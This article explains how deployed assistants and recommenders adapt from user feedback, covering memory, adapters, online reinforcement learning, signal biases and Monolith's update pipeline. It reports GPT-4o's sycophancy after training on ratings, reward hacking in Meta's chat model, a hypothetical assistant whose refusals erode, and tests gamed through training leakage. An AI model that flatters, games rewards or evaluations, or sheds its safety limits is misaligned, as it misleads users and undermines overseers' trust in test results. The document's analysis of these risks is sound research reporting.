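# Updating AI assistants and recommender systems from live user interaction without losing safety

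## What changes when a deployed system learns from its users

A recommender system chooses which items, such as videos, products or advertisements, a person sees. An AI assistant answers requests in ordinary language and increasingly carries out tasks such as editing code. Both run on a trained model, whose outputs are determined by its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the simplest arrangement, engineers train the model, test it, deploy it and leave it unchanged until they replace it. Few large systems still work quite like that. Live adaptation is any change in a deployed system's behaviour caused by its users' interactions. It can happen through the current conversation, through stored notes about a person and, in some products, through changes to the weights.

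### The learning cycle

When a viewer on a short-video app watches a cooking clip to the end and taps the like button, the server logs the tap as a user signal (a recorded action that serves as evidence of quality). It then matches the tap with a record of the information used to choose the clip, and the pair becomes one training example. A training program uses the example to adjust the numbers that represent this viewer and this clip. The machines that serve the app receive the new numbers, and her next screen is slightly different. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a production system at ByteDance that sends such updates to its serving machines at intervals of minutes.

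A coding assistant goes through the same steps more slowly. A programmer asks for a bug fix, the assistant edits three files, and the programmer either keeps the edits or writes back that something broke. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, collects reactions like these from users of its Composer model, converts them into a numerical reward, and adjusts all the model's weights to increase that reward. This produces a new checkpoint, a saved version of the weights that engineers can test, release or restore. Cursor's engineers run their test suites on it and, if they find no significant regression, release it to handle later requests. The whole round takes about five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 company account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues.

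In both products, the system's outputs affect the data it learns from next, which engineers call a feedback loop. A clip that nobody sees gets no likes, and an assistant that rarely edits code gets few reactions to its edits. A model trained on a new encyclopaedia every night would also keep changing, but its behaviour would not affect what the encyclopaedia contained.

The five-hour cycle leaves time for a test before each release. A cycle of about a minute is too short for a person to review each update, so the operator has to rely on automatic limits and on monitoring after release.

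### Four places where the change can sit

The quickest adaptation happens in the context, the text or recent activity that a model processes before producing its next output. If a user asks an assistant to stop using bullet points, the next reply can comply without any change to the model's weights. A recommender adapts in much the same way when it takes the last ten clips a user watched as input. The change affects one user, usually for one session, and opening a new conversation undoes it. Even so, one session can include a lot of text. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the news site Transformer, puts several companies' context windows at one to two million tokens (fragments of words), and two million tokens is about 25 novels.

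A stored memory or user profile lasts longer. The assistant's software saves facts about a person in a separate database and adds the relevant ones to later conversations. The change also affects one user, and takes effect from the next conversation that draws on the stored note. The user does not always write the note. ChatGPT has a background process called "dreaming" that picks out useful information from past chats, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. Undoing the change requires deleting the stored information wherever it appears. OpenAI's *Memory FAQ* says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, and that the same information may also be in a memory summary, files or connected apps. Deletions take time to propagate, and OpenAI may keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

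The third place is a small set of parameters inside or beside the model. Recommenders hold an embedding, a row of numbers, for each user and each item, and training can change a few rows without touching the rest. Updates can arrive within minutes. A change to a viewer's own row mostly affects her, while a change to a clip's row affects everyone to whom the app might show the clip. An operator can undo a bad update by restoring a saved copy, but loses whatever the system has learned since that copy was made. ByteDance saves its training servers once a day to protect against machine failure, so a full restore could lose a day of learning. Language models have a rough equivalent in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds a small set of trainable weights, called an adapter, to a fixed base model. Engineers can train an adapter in a separate run, use it for one customer or for all, and remove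 it to get the exact base model back.

Changing the whole model's weights is the slowest route, taking from hours to months, and it affects everyone who uses that model. The practical way to undo such a change is a rollback, which returns users to an earlier version. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The update was trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the new version flattered people and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI first changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and then spent about 24 hours on a full rollback (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). A rollback discards the good changes along with the bad. Nobody can yet reliably remove a single harmful lesson from the weights and leave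 the others in place, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026).

### Why operators adapt at all

The oldest reason for a deployed system to learn from its users is concept drift, a change over time in the relation between what a system observes and what it should predict. Liu and colleagues contrast recommendation, where a viewer's interest can shift from one minute to the next, with vision and language, where they say patterns barely change over centuries. They overstate the stability of language, but it does change more slowly than viewers' interests. New items add to the problem because a clip uploaded this morning has no history, and the system can only recommend it sensibly once some people have reacted to it. Similarly, a coding assistant trained in January has no information about a software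 library released in March.

Assistants also face a gap between training tasks and real use. Developers train coding models in simulated environments, which can copy a computer quite faithfully. Simulating the person who gives the instructions, changes her mind and judges the result is much harder. Jackson and colleagues give this as their main reason for training on real interactions, since using real users removes the modelling error altogether. Interest in learning from users also comes from a common complaint that they have to correct the same mistake again and again. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* notes that a deployed system is often no better on day 500 than on day one.

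### What safety means for a system that changes

For a system that adapts, safety comes to four requirements:

- The system keeps to its limits on content and conduct. An assistant refuses to write working malware, for instance, and a recommender does not show a child material meant for adults.
- It does not harm or manipulate its users, and this includes harm that they enjoy at the time. Sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree or flatter at the expense of accuracy or the user's interest, belongs here.
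- It resists hostile input. If a chat model updated its weights on every piece of feedback, Transformer points out, bad actors could easily make it racist for everyone.
- It stays within tested behaviour, so that somebody has evidence about how it acts in the situations it meets.

The last requirement, staying within the tested range, differs from the other three because a system can violate it without doing any harm. But the evidence that a system meets the other three comes mostly from tests, so an operator whose system has drifted outside that range is relying on luck.

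A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Under this order, a government institute can write a useful report on a model because users will get the same model it examined. If the weights keep changing after deployment, users get a series of later versions instead. The Initiative imagines a coding assistant that passes its refusal tests and then learns from user satisfaction. Users occasionally object to a refusal, and most of those who object have legitimate work to do. Training on their reactions makes the assistant slightly more willing to comply each time, until the original test result no longer applies, even though no one has attacked the system. This is a thought experiment rather than a measurement, but it doesn't depend on anything unusual happening.

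Testing more often helps, but if the test conversations enter the training data, the model may get better at passing the tests without becoming safer.

The Initiative treats memory separately because it doesn't change the model's weights and users can delete it. That distinction is sound for undoing changes, but it understates how much memory matters for testing. An evaluation on an account with an empty memory shows how the assistant behaves with a new user, and the assistant may behave differently after two years of accumulated notes. OpenAI reported that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but said it had no evidence of a broad effect.

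### Stability against plasticity

Plasticity is how readily a system learns new things, and stability is how well it retains what it can already do. Engineers want both, but changing a setting to increase one often reduces the other.

A toy recommender shows the conflict. Suppose it keeps an estimated click rate for each clip and updates it after each showing: new estimate = old estimate + *s* × (outcome − old estimate). The outcome is 1 for a click and 0 for no click, and *s* is the step size. If a clip's true click rate jumps from 10% to 30%, the estimate closes half the gap, on average, in about 7 showings with *s* = 0.1 and about 69 with *s* = 0.01.

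However, the faster setting gives noisier estimates. Once the estimates have settled around the true rate *p*, their variance is *s*/(2 − *s*) × *p*(1 − *p*), so the standard deviation is about 10 percentage points for the fast estimate and about 3 for the slow one. The fast setting is also easier to attack. Twenty fake clicks in a row raise its estimate from 30% to 91%, while the slow estimate rises only to 43%.

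Each weight in a neural network serves many purposes, so new training can overwrite old abilities, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Refusals and other safety behaviour can be lost in the same way because they are stored in the same weights as everything else. Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) write in *CLaaS* that a deployed agent should ideally adapt from accumulated experience, keep its prior capabilities, and carry its gains over to future tasks.

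One partial answer is to update different parts of the system at different rates. ByteDance updates embeddings every few minutes and the shared layers of its network once a day, although it chose that split to save bandwidth and memory rather than for safety. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes deliberately keeping safety behaviour in a stable component and confining live learning to one that can change. It does not claim that anyone has fully developed the idea.

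### How often real systems update

Published intervals between updates range from minutes to months. Cursor's other model, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, and *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) reports an update cycle of under two hours. At the slower end, *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. All the figures below come from the companies, and the last two intervals are averages calculated from their release counts.

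| System | What changes | Interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance Monolith | User and item embeddings | Minutes | Liu and colleagues |
| Cursor Tab | Model weights | 1.5 to 2 hours | Jain |
| Cursor Composer | Model weights | As little as 5 hours | Jackson and colleagues |
| ByteDance Monolith | Shared network layers | 1 day | Liu and colleagues |
| Meta's chat characters | Model weights | About 1 month (8 versions, August 2024 to April 2025) | Nie and colleagues |
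| GPT‑4o in ChatGPT | Model weights | 2 to 3 months (5 major updates in the year from May 2024) | OpenAI |

The interval between updates limits which tests are possible. Meta's team ran seven-day A/B tests of its new versions, randomly giving some users the new version and others the current one. In seven days, Composer at its fastest would go through 33 checkpoints and Tab at least 84, so a week-long test could not judge any single checkpoint. Cursor's engineers can either run shorter tests, which miss effects that take longer to appear, or compare a series of versions against a fixed one.

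As of late 2026, most chat assistants still change through periodic releases and memory rather than continuous updates to their weights. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 (ETV Bharat, *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding*, 2026), and OpenAI released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 (thezvi, *AI #196*). Between releases, assistants use stored notes to personalise their responses. ChatGPT remembers details about its users, and Anthropic's Claude Code has an "auto memory" for their preferences and feedback, according to Hornstein in *A Startup Emerges From Stealth With Highly Personalized AI*.

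Conversations can still affect the weights more slowly, through training, so one person's saved memories can contribute to a model that everyone uses. According to OpenAI's *Your Year with ChatGPT*, the company may train on users' chats and saved memories if they have "Improve the model for everyone" switched on, but by default it does not train on those of Team, Enterprise or Education customers.

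More direct methods remain at the research stage. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (The Rio Times, 2026) describes a November experiment in which a model edited some of its own weights and raised its score on held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The experiment used one model family and graded exercises instead of live users, and it had no independent replication.

Providers update models without renaming them, and outsiders have little information about how often. OpenAI admitted that it did not proactively announce its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

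## Choosing which user signals to learn from

Before any part of a system can adapt, its operator has to decide which recorded actions count as evidence that an output was good. More data does not correct a mistake in this choice. If a failed answer enters the training set as a success, the system learns to repeat the failure.

### What people do and what they say they want

Suppose a woman watches short clips for forty minutes at midnight, then asks for fewer of them in a survey the next morning. Her watch time suggests the evening was a success, which conflicts with her survey answer. Neither signal is conclusive, because watch time reflects habit and autoplay as well as interest, and a survey answer may describe the person she would like to be. Researchers have therefore run field experiments comparing engagement with stated preference.

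Thumbs ratings, thanks and complaints are also explicit feedback, but each is about one answer and usually comes soon after it. The main candidate signals compare as follows.

| Signal | Delay | Coverage | What it misses | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | Seconds | Almost every screen shown | Everything after the click | Favours titles and pictures that promise too much |
| Watch time | Seconds to hours | Every item played | Whether the viewer was glad of it later | Favours long items and screens left running |
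| Thumbs up or down | Seconds to minutes | Under 1% of replies in the logs below | Nearly everyone, since few people rate | Rewards a pleasant tone and a friendly goodbye |
| Continued conversation | Minutes | Every reply | The reason for continuing | People also continue because the answer was wrong |
| Edits that persist | Hours to weeks | Only work the operator can track | Answers that involve no edit | Faulty code survives if nobody runs it |
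| Complaint or repeated request | The next message | A minority of conversations | People who leave silently, and errors they did not notice | People also complain about correct answers |
| Survey | Days to weeks | The few who respond | Which output caused the opinion | Answers depend on memory, mood and wording |

A click also depends on the item's position on the screen, so it is safer to read it as a preference among the options shown than as approval. Surveys have an advantage over the other signals because the operator chooses whom to ask and can see who did not reply, whereas people who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button select themselves. A sensible approach is to train on the plentiful behavioural data and use a small random survey to check that the trained system gives people what they want.

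### How often users react

Users rarely rate responses. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant inside Google, in which 372 developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%). A language model that classified their follow-up messages found positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of turns, and about seven in eight of those were negative. Its labels matched those of human readers 75% of the time. It did better on negative messages (85%) than on positive ones (69%), but only after the team removed pasted error logs, which the model had misclassified as anger.

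Tencent's figures show a similar gap. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) sampled 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant from users who had agreed to share their logs. They found 65 dislikes, 199 complaints, 4,773 rephrased requests and 10,337 repeated ones. A team that trained only on dislikes would miss almost all the evidence of trouble. The larger numbers are also less certain, since someone who repeats a request may just want a second poem. Hong and colleagues had a language model check each match. They warn that sharing an answer is ambiguous too, because people share bad answers to complain about them.

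Users often give feedback in long conversations, but they rarely give praise. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled 109 conversations from two public collections released in 2023 and 2024, and found feedback in more than half of the later user messages. When GPT‑4o mini, a small model of the time, was used to extract feedback automatically, it found only 36% of it, and 61% of what it flagged was actually feedback.

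A complaint can also explain what went wrong, which a thumbs-down cannot. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a user who asks for a yes or a no, receives a full sentence, and objects. The method computes the probability of each token in the model's answer twice, with and without the objection in view, and takes the difference:

log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

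Here π is the model's probability, x is the request, o is the objection and yᵢ is the token. Training reinforces tokens that the objection makes more likely and discourages those it makes less likely. In principle, this can make the surplus words less likely without making the word "yes" less likely.

Using the content of complaints does not always help. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model rewrite criticised answers using the criticism, then trained a model on the results. Its performance improved on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. They also found that the simpler method of training a model to make praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely can make it worse.

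### When a good sign is a bad one

The same action can mean opposite things in different products. If a user sends another message within 10 minutes, Meta's team treats it as a sign that a chat character was engaging, which is plausible for a product people use for company. At Google, conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. A coding assistant trained to prolong conversations could learn to fix bugs only partially.

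Training on praise has a different problem, which is that it would reward the model for answering requests it should have refused. In both chat collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. Liu, Zhang and Choi read examples and found users praising the model for answering such requests, and sometimes encouraging it further as part of a jailbreak (an attempt to talk a model out of its safety rules). Complaints looked less dangerous. Refusals made up under 3% of responses and were not noticeably more common among the answers that drew complaints. This is mild evidence against the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's hypothetical scenario, in which an assistant stops refusing because users object to refusals. However, the logs come from older models, and a small share of a large number of responses can still be many refusals.

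A user's reaction cannot reveal an error that the user did not notice. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer she does not understand, or pleased with a plausible one that is subtly wrong.

### Why Meta kept its signal models out of reinforcement learning

When ratings are sparse, developers can train a model to predict them. For Meta's chat characters, Nie and colleagues trained user-signal models, classifiers that take a conversation and a candidate reply and estimate the chance of a particular user reaction. They tried five reactions: continuing the conversation within 10 minutes, a love emoji, a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down and written feedback. Such a model can score every reply, including the great majority that nobody rated. The predictions for continuing and for thumbs-up agreed closely with the team's main reward model, which learned from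 trained annotators' comparisons of replies.

The team nevertheless found four biases, including two related to when users give feedback. Users often give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to an early clarifying question, so the model learned to prefer a wordy reply to a useful question. Users also tend to give a thumbs-up as they say goodbye, when thanks and flattery are common, so the classifier associates flattery with approval. Nie and colleagues compare this with the sycophancy that followed OpenAI's use of thumbs ratings as a reward for GPT‑4o.

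The ratio of positive to negative ratings also varies by use. Suppose romantic role-play receives nine thumbs-up for every thumbs-down, and image requests receive three for every two. A classifier can then predict ratings fairly well by recognising romantic role-play, without assessing the reply. The remaining bias comes from the user's mood earlier in the conversation. If a user was already happy three messages ago, the classifier scores the latest reply higher because of it.

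These faults matter most in reinforcement learning, where a chat model shifts towards whichever of its replies score higher. Over many rounds, its replies tend to exploit any weakness in the scoring. This leads to reward hacking, in which the reward rises without serving its purpose. The team had seen a form of this in its twelfth model. A reward model rated that model above its predecessor in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic. In the A/B test, engagement depth (a measure of how much active users engaged) fell by 2.9%.

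Meta's team now uses predictions of whether a user will continue the conversation or give a thumbs-up only to help rank several candidate replies. It then selects examples for later training from those replies. A biased score can still lead the team to select the wrong reply, but only from those a model has already written. The team does not report how large each bias was, and it regards the use of user signals in reinforcement learning as an open question.

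### A small model retrained every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) used simulations to test how much damage a flawed signal does over weeks of training. A small language model attempts 30 tasks a day, a simulated user reacts to each attempt, and a judge decides which attempts to use for training. Overnight, training adjusts a LoRA adapter to make the accepted attempts more likely. The model starts the next day with the new adapter, so each night's training builds on the judge's earlier decisions. Kongsilp completed 127 such runs, the longest lasting a year.

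Most of the runs took place in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the model has to find and buy a product that matches a request. The score, from 0 to 100, is the average match on 50 tasks kept out of training. The model began at about 13. In the first experiment, only the judge differed between conditions, with five runs planned for each:

| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Mean score on day 14 |
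|---|---|---|
| True outcome | The shop's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | The user's reaction, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | Its own review of the attempt | 27 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Its own review plus the reaction | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

The self-judging runs rose and then fell, which their averages don't show. By day 7 they had reached 55, almost level with the runs trained on true outcomes, but they fell by half within a week. Adding the user's words did not prevent the decline. When Kongsilp tested that condition for a year in five new runs, the average peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level by day 14 and ended at 5, with three runs at zero. A run trained on true outcomes stayed between 55 and 64 for the rest of the year. Four adapter designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, also declined.

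The cause of the decay in the self-judging runs is not settled. Failed attempts made up between 17% and 47% of the lessons in these runs and are the obvious explanation, but their share only weakly distinguished the good runs from the bad ones. Larger models are also biased judges. Hong and colleagues found that GPT‑5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred answers from their own model families in 75% to 84% of comparisons, although Claude Opus 4.7 rated its own family's answers lower.

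#### Thanks for a failure

Kongsilp's alternative was a separate model that judges the learner from the user's reaction, without access to the work itself. This model's weights stay fixed during a run, so the learner cannot change how it is judged. The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly, and runs that used it averaged 40 on day 14. The second version showed a serious weakness when tested with a more lifelike user, who might complain, thank the assistant politely and leave, or move on without saying anything.

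Two of the five runs with that version reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In one case, the user had asked for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60, and the model bought nothing. The user thanked it warmly for trying and left. The reader gave this reaction the top score with a confidence of 0.92, so the model learned from the failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Each of the three failed runs had learned from one to three such farewells on its first night.

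The third version first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result, and scores it only if it is. On recorded reactions, it misclassified 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, compared with 15.8% for the previous version. It also recognised fewer plain acceptances (59%, down from 70%). Four of its five runs were between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth fell to zero after learning from a single polite farewell.

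Even the four good runs had fallen to between 9 and 22 by day 60, although no more than 10% of their lessons were failures. They had received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the runs trained on true outcomes. The shortage of lessons may explain the decline, but some earlier runs had kept their gains for two weeks on even fewer. Training on true outcomes with only two lessons a day would settle the question, but Kongsilp did not run that test.

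#### What the correlation can support

Among the 97 of 127 runs that used the 14-day WebShop setup and learned at least once, those with a larger share of failed attempts among their lessons tended to score lower on day 14 (rank correlation −0.81). This figure overstates the effect of bad lessons, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures for the judge to accept. Without the runs trained on true outcomes, which had no failed attempts among their lessons, the correlation was −0.61.

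The first night gives better evidence because all the models start at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader in the main experiments, seven learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended between 0 and 3. Of the other thirteen, twelve finished at 28 or above, and the one that finished lower never learned anything. An early bad lesson does so much harm because these runs had at most six lessons on the first night, so a single failure could make up most of the training.

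#### Customers who cannot see the result

The last experiment moved to τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the model changes bookings and orders in a database. The simulated customers see the conversation but not the database, so they sincerely thanked the agent even when it had used the wrong payment method or missed a detail. The third reader correctly recognised their thanks, and as a result 80% of the accepted lessons were failures. The larger model's completion rate on the test tasks fell from 23% to 4% in 30 days.

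The same model still fell to 13% when trained on true outcomes. About three quarters of the correct lessons came from airline tasks, where small models succeed more often. The model's airline score rose from 28% to 35%, while its score on telecom tasks, which it never practised, dropped from 32% to 10%. With three runs per condition, this is only weak evidence that learning from success narrows a model towards what it already does well.

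#### How far the result carries

The study is a single-author preprint that used models of 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters and no real users. Kongsilp wrote the shop's simulated user and built the third reader after seeing the second one fail with that user. The third reader's labelling guide even contains a farewell almost identical to the one in the loafers case. Conditions also differed between judges, because failed attempts led to a second try and extra training material under every judge except the true outcome. In the shop, the model learned almost nothing beyond completing a purchase. With true outcomes, the share of tasks ending in a purchase rose from 19% to 99%, while the quality of each purchase hardly changed. A subtler skill might take longer to learn and might not be lost so completely.

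The speed of collapse may therefore be specific to this setting, but the problem with learning from thanks looks more general. Kongsilp also used a 32-billion-parameter model to label training examples for the reader, and that model mislabeled half of the sarcastic reactions and half of the politely unhappy ones as approval. And if a customer cannot see a booking, no reader, whatever its size, can tell from her reaction that the booking is wrong.

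Kongsilp suggests learning from users' later actions instead, such as a return, a cancellation or a repeated request, so that a polite farewell counts only as no purchase. Nobody has tested this over long runs, and the evidence would arrive late.

### How many accepted lessons are sound

A judge can look strict and still let through a damaging number of failures. If a share *p* of attempts succeed, and the judge accepts a share *a* of the successes and a share *b* of the failures, then:

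sound share of lessons = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Kongsilp's third reader accepted 44% of the held-out reactions that a larger model had labelled positive and about 3% of the rest. These rates measure agreement with the larger model's labels, but for the example we treat them as acceptance rates for true successes and failures and apply them to 1,000 attempts.

| | 10% of attempts succeed | 60% of attempts succeed |
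|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted | 44 of 100 | 264 of 600 |
| Failures accepted | 27 of 900 | 12 of 400 |
| Sound share of lessons | 62% | 96% |

Both columns use the same judge. At a 10% success rate there are nine failures for every success, so even if the judge wrongly accepts only 3% of failures, they make up more than a third of the training set. Raising the share of real successes to 90% would require cutting that error rate to about 0.5%. If training on the accepted failures then lowers the success rate to 5%, real successes will make up only 44% of the next round's training set.

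Current language models are much less strict when they judge an answer without seeing how the user reacted. Hong and colleagues tested 26 models on answers that users had liked or disliked. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, accepted 89% of the good answers but also 38.5% of the bad ones. A reward model they trained on about 17,000 rated examples did better, accepting 82% of the good answers and 27.6% of the bad ones. If only 10% of answers were good, about a quarter of those the reward model accepted would be good. Such a judge may be adequate for a mature product where most answers succeed, but it is a poor choice for teaching a new skill.

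### Admitting a signal

If a travel company wants its booking assistant to learn from customers' thanks, its engineers can run three checks on that signal before adding any of it to the training set.

1. Can the user see the outcome? A customer can tell whether the assistant was polite and whether it offered a flight at the right time. She cannot tell whether it charged the right card or followed the fare rules. Her thanks can count as evidence about the conversation, but the company needs another source for the booking, such as an automatic comparison of the database with her request. If no such source exists, it should not train on thanks for completed bookings.

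2. How often does a failure pass as a success? The engineers collect failed bookings whose outcome they have verified, run the judge on the customers' reactions and count how many it accepts. If it accepts none out of 600, they can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.5%. They then put the measured rate into the formula with the assistant's actual success rate, separately for each kind of task. A pooled figure can hide a bad case: when Kongsilp tested the second reader on kinds of task missing from its training, it accepted between 0.5% and 8.1% of negative reactions, and booking and ordering was the worst.

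3. What happens to unclear reactions? Silence, "I guess that'll do" and thanks for trying should produce no lesson in either direction. The engineers also need to count what remains after this filter, by task and by day. If only two clear lessons a day survive, or three quarters of them concern one kind of booking, the company should add verified outcomes and rebalance the examples before it trains. Loosening the filter to get more lessons would let the polite farewells back in.

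## Updating a recommender within minutes

A recommender that learns within minutes has to quickly turn each user action into a training example, then send the updated parameters to the servers that choose what people see. ByteDance's Monolith does both. Liu and colleagues published its design in 2022, and systems described in 2026 still follow most of the same steps.

### From a tap to a training example

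In Monolith, a viewer's reactions and the features (the information the model used to choose a clip) arrive in separate streams, possibly out of order. A program called the joiner matches them by a key unique to each request and puts each pair in a queue, which the training machines read continuously.

Some reactions come days later, as when a shopper sees a coat on Monday and buys it on Thursday. Three days of features for every user would not fit in memory, so the joiner moves to disk any features that have waited too long. When an action arrives, the joiner checks the memory first and then the disk.

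This makes the match possible, but the model still has to learn something about the coat between Monday and Thursday. Suppose 1,000 clicks on an advertisement eventually lead to 30 purchases, 12 of them within an hour. A model trained after an hour learns a purchase rate of 1.2%. Waiting a week would give it the correct rate of 3%, but tastes may have changed by then. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between fresh models and correct labels. The usual compromise is to train on the early labels and correct statistically for the purchases still to come. Continuous training can be worth the effort. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction* (2026), a benchmark on purchases that customers do not return for a refund, every continuously trained model beat the models trained offline.

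Most displays end without a click, and these negative examples can swamp the few positive ones. Monolith trains on only a sample of the negatives, which makes clicks look more common than they are. Suppose 1,000 displays produce 20 clicks and the system keeps one in ten of the 980 others. The model then sees 20 clicks in 118 examples and learns a click rate of 17%. To undo this, the serving machines apply a log-odds correction:

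corrected log-odds = model's log-odds + log(share of negatives kept)

In the example, the model's odds are 20 to 98. Multiplying them by 0.1 gives 20 to 980, or the true rate of 2%. The correction does not change the order of clips ranked by a single prediction, but it matters when the operator uses the prediction as a probability, for instance to price an advertisement.

### Sending only what changed

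A production model at ByteDance usually takes up several terabytes, most of it embeddings. Sending the whole model every minute would overload the network and double the memory that the serving machines need. But only a small share of users and clips appear in training examples in any given minute, so Monolith keeps a list of the embedding rows changed since the last transfer and sends only those. If 100,000 rows of 1,024 numbers change in a minute, the transfer is about 400 megabytes.

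Many older systems saved memory by letting several IDs share a row, so one person's taps could shift a stranger's recommendations. Monolith's separate rows gave consistently better predictions in ByteDance's tests. To limit memory use, Monolith creates a row only for IDs that appear often enough, and deletes rows that have been inactive for a set period.

The system updates the shared layers, also called dense layers, once a day, when traffic is lowest. These layers change much more slowly than the embeddings, and Liu and colleagues saw no noticeable loss from combining embeddings that are minutes old with layers up to a day old.

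They had also expected daily snapshots (saved copies) of the training machines to be too infrequent, but saw almost no loss of quality. They explain this by assuming 1,000 machines, each with a 0.01% chance of failing on a given day, so that one fails about every ten days. If 15 million daily users are spread evenly across the machines, each failure loses a day's learning about 15,000 users.

That calculation covers only hardware failures. If a faulty signal corrupts rows on every machine, restoring the last snapshot affects all 15 million users, and the snapshot may already contain the damage. To protect against bad learning, an operator has to keep several older snapshots and know when the bad data began.

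### What the extra speed achieved

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy with AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen display that led to a click higher than a randomly chosen one that did not. On a scale of 0 to 100, random guessing scores 50 and a perfect ranking scores 100.

They tested update intervals in a simulation on seven days of public advertising data from the company Criteo. They trained a model on the first five days and split the other two into 10, 50 or 100 pieces, which correspond to intervals of roughly 5 hours, 1 hour and 30 minutes. The model predicted the clicks in each piece before training on it. For comparison, a batch-trained model, trained only on the first five days, predicted the same clicks.

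| Update interval | AUC with updates | AUC with batch training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66 | 79.42 | 0.24 |
| 1 hour | 79.78 | 79.44 | 0.34 |
| 30 minutes | 79.80 | 79.43 | 0.37 |

Updating every five hours gives about two thirds of the largest gain, and shortening the interval from an hour to 30 minutes adds only 0.02 points. The simulation included no interval shorter than 30 minutes, so it gives little support to the paper's conclusion that the interval should be as short as possible.

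ByteDance also ran a live test on one of its advertising models. On each of the seven days, AUC was between 14.0% and 18.1% higher with online training than with batch training. The gain in the simulation was under 0.5%. The paper does not explain the gap or report how often the company refreshed the batch-trained model. If that model was several days old, daily updates might have achieved much of the same improvement.

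Both tests measured accuracy. They did not record whether people were satisfied, complained or wished they had spent less time on the app. AUC rises when a model gets better at predicting what people will click, even if clicking harms them. For example, if a man with a gambling problem clicks every betting advertisement he sees, a model that learns this within minutes becomes more accurate.

More recent measurements confirm that accuracy can decay quickly, but the rate varies. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, found that more than 10% of the embeddings in a ByteDance production system changed within 10 minutes. Over an hour, a model without updates had an average AUC 0.19%, 1.29% and 2.24% lower on three datasets than a model updated every 10 minutes. An operator should therefore measure the decay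 on its own traffic before speeding up updates. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports that training on a small, well-chosen subset of new data can make updates more efficient while keeping the model robust to drift.

### What platforms run now

Meta has cut one part of the delay to seconds. On Instagram Reels, an early ranking stage scores about a thousand candidate videos per request, using item embeddings computed in advance. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin et al., 2026) describes a system that sends new item embeddings to the serving machines every 15 seconds, with nearly all arriving within about 21 seconds. The earlier system took around five minutes. It had an embedding ready for only 10–20% of videos less than 15 minutes old and gave the rest a fixed low score. Its hourly full refresh also overwrote recent embeddings with older ones.

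Meta reports that views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled, and the share of new videos that reached 10,000 views within three days rose by 5–6%. Na and colleagues warn that short A/B tests understate the benefit, because new videos attract less engagement at first. They do not report any effect on harmful content. The fastest quarter of new videos now reach their first viewer in 40–45% less time, which leaves less time for a safety check before anyone sees them.

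Other companies are replacing the whole recommendation pipeline with one generative model. A conventional recommender uses fast models to pick candidates and slower ones to rank them. A generative recommender produces its suggestions as short sequences of codes, much as a language model produces words. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes a system of this kind that Yandex's music service tested. Every track has three codes, each from a list of 32,000, and similar tracks share their first codes. The model can therefore apply what it has learned about existing songs to a similar new one.

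Sona sends new weights to its serving machines every 10 minutes. The median time from a listener's action to a model that has learned from it is 45 minutes, partly because the system waits 15 minutes to group actions into sessions. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) also sends new weights every 10 minutes, and its model usually learns from events less than an hour old. In both systems, the model that serves users is trained with help from a larger "teacher" model, which engineers refresh only once a day.

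Sona's developers also record exactly how much of a listener's history the model had when it chose a track, so that training does not use later information by mistake. They remove suspected bot activity and suspected fraud from the training data. They also exclude traffic from experimental models, whose choices would otherwise influence the main model's training.

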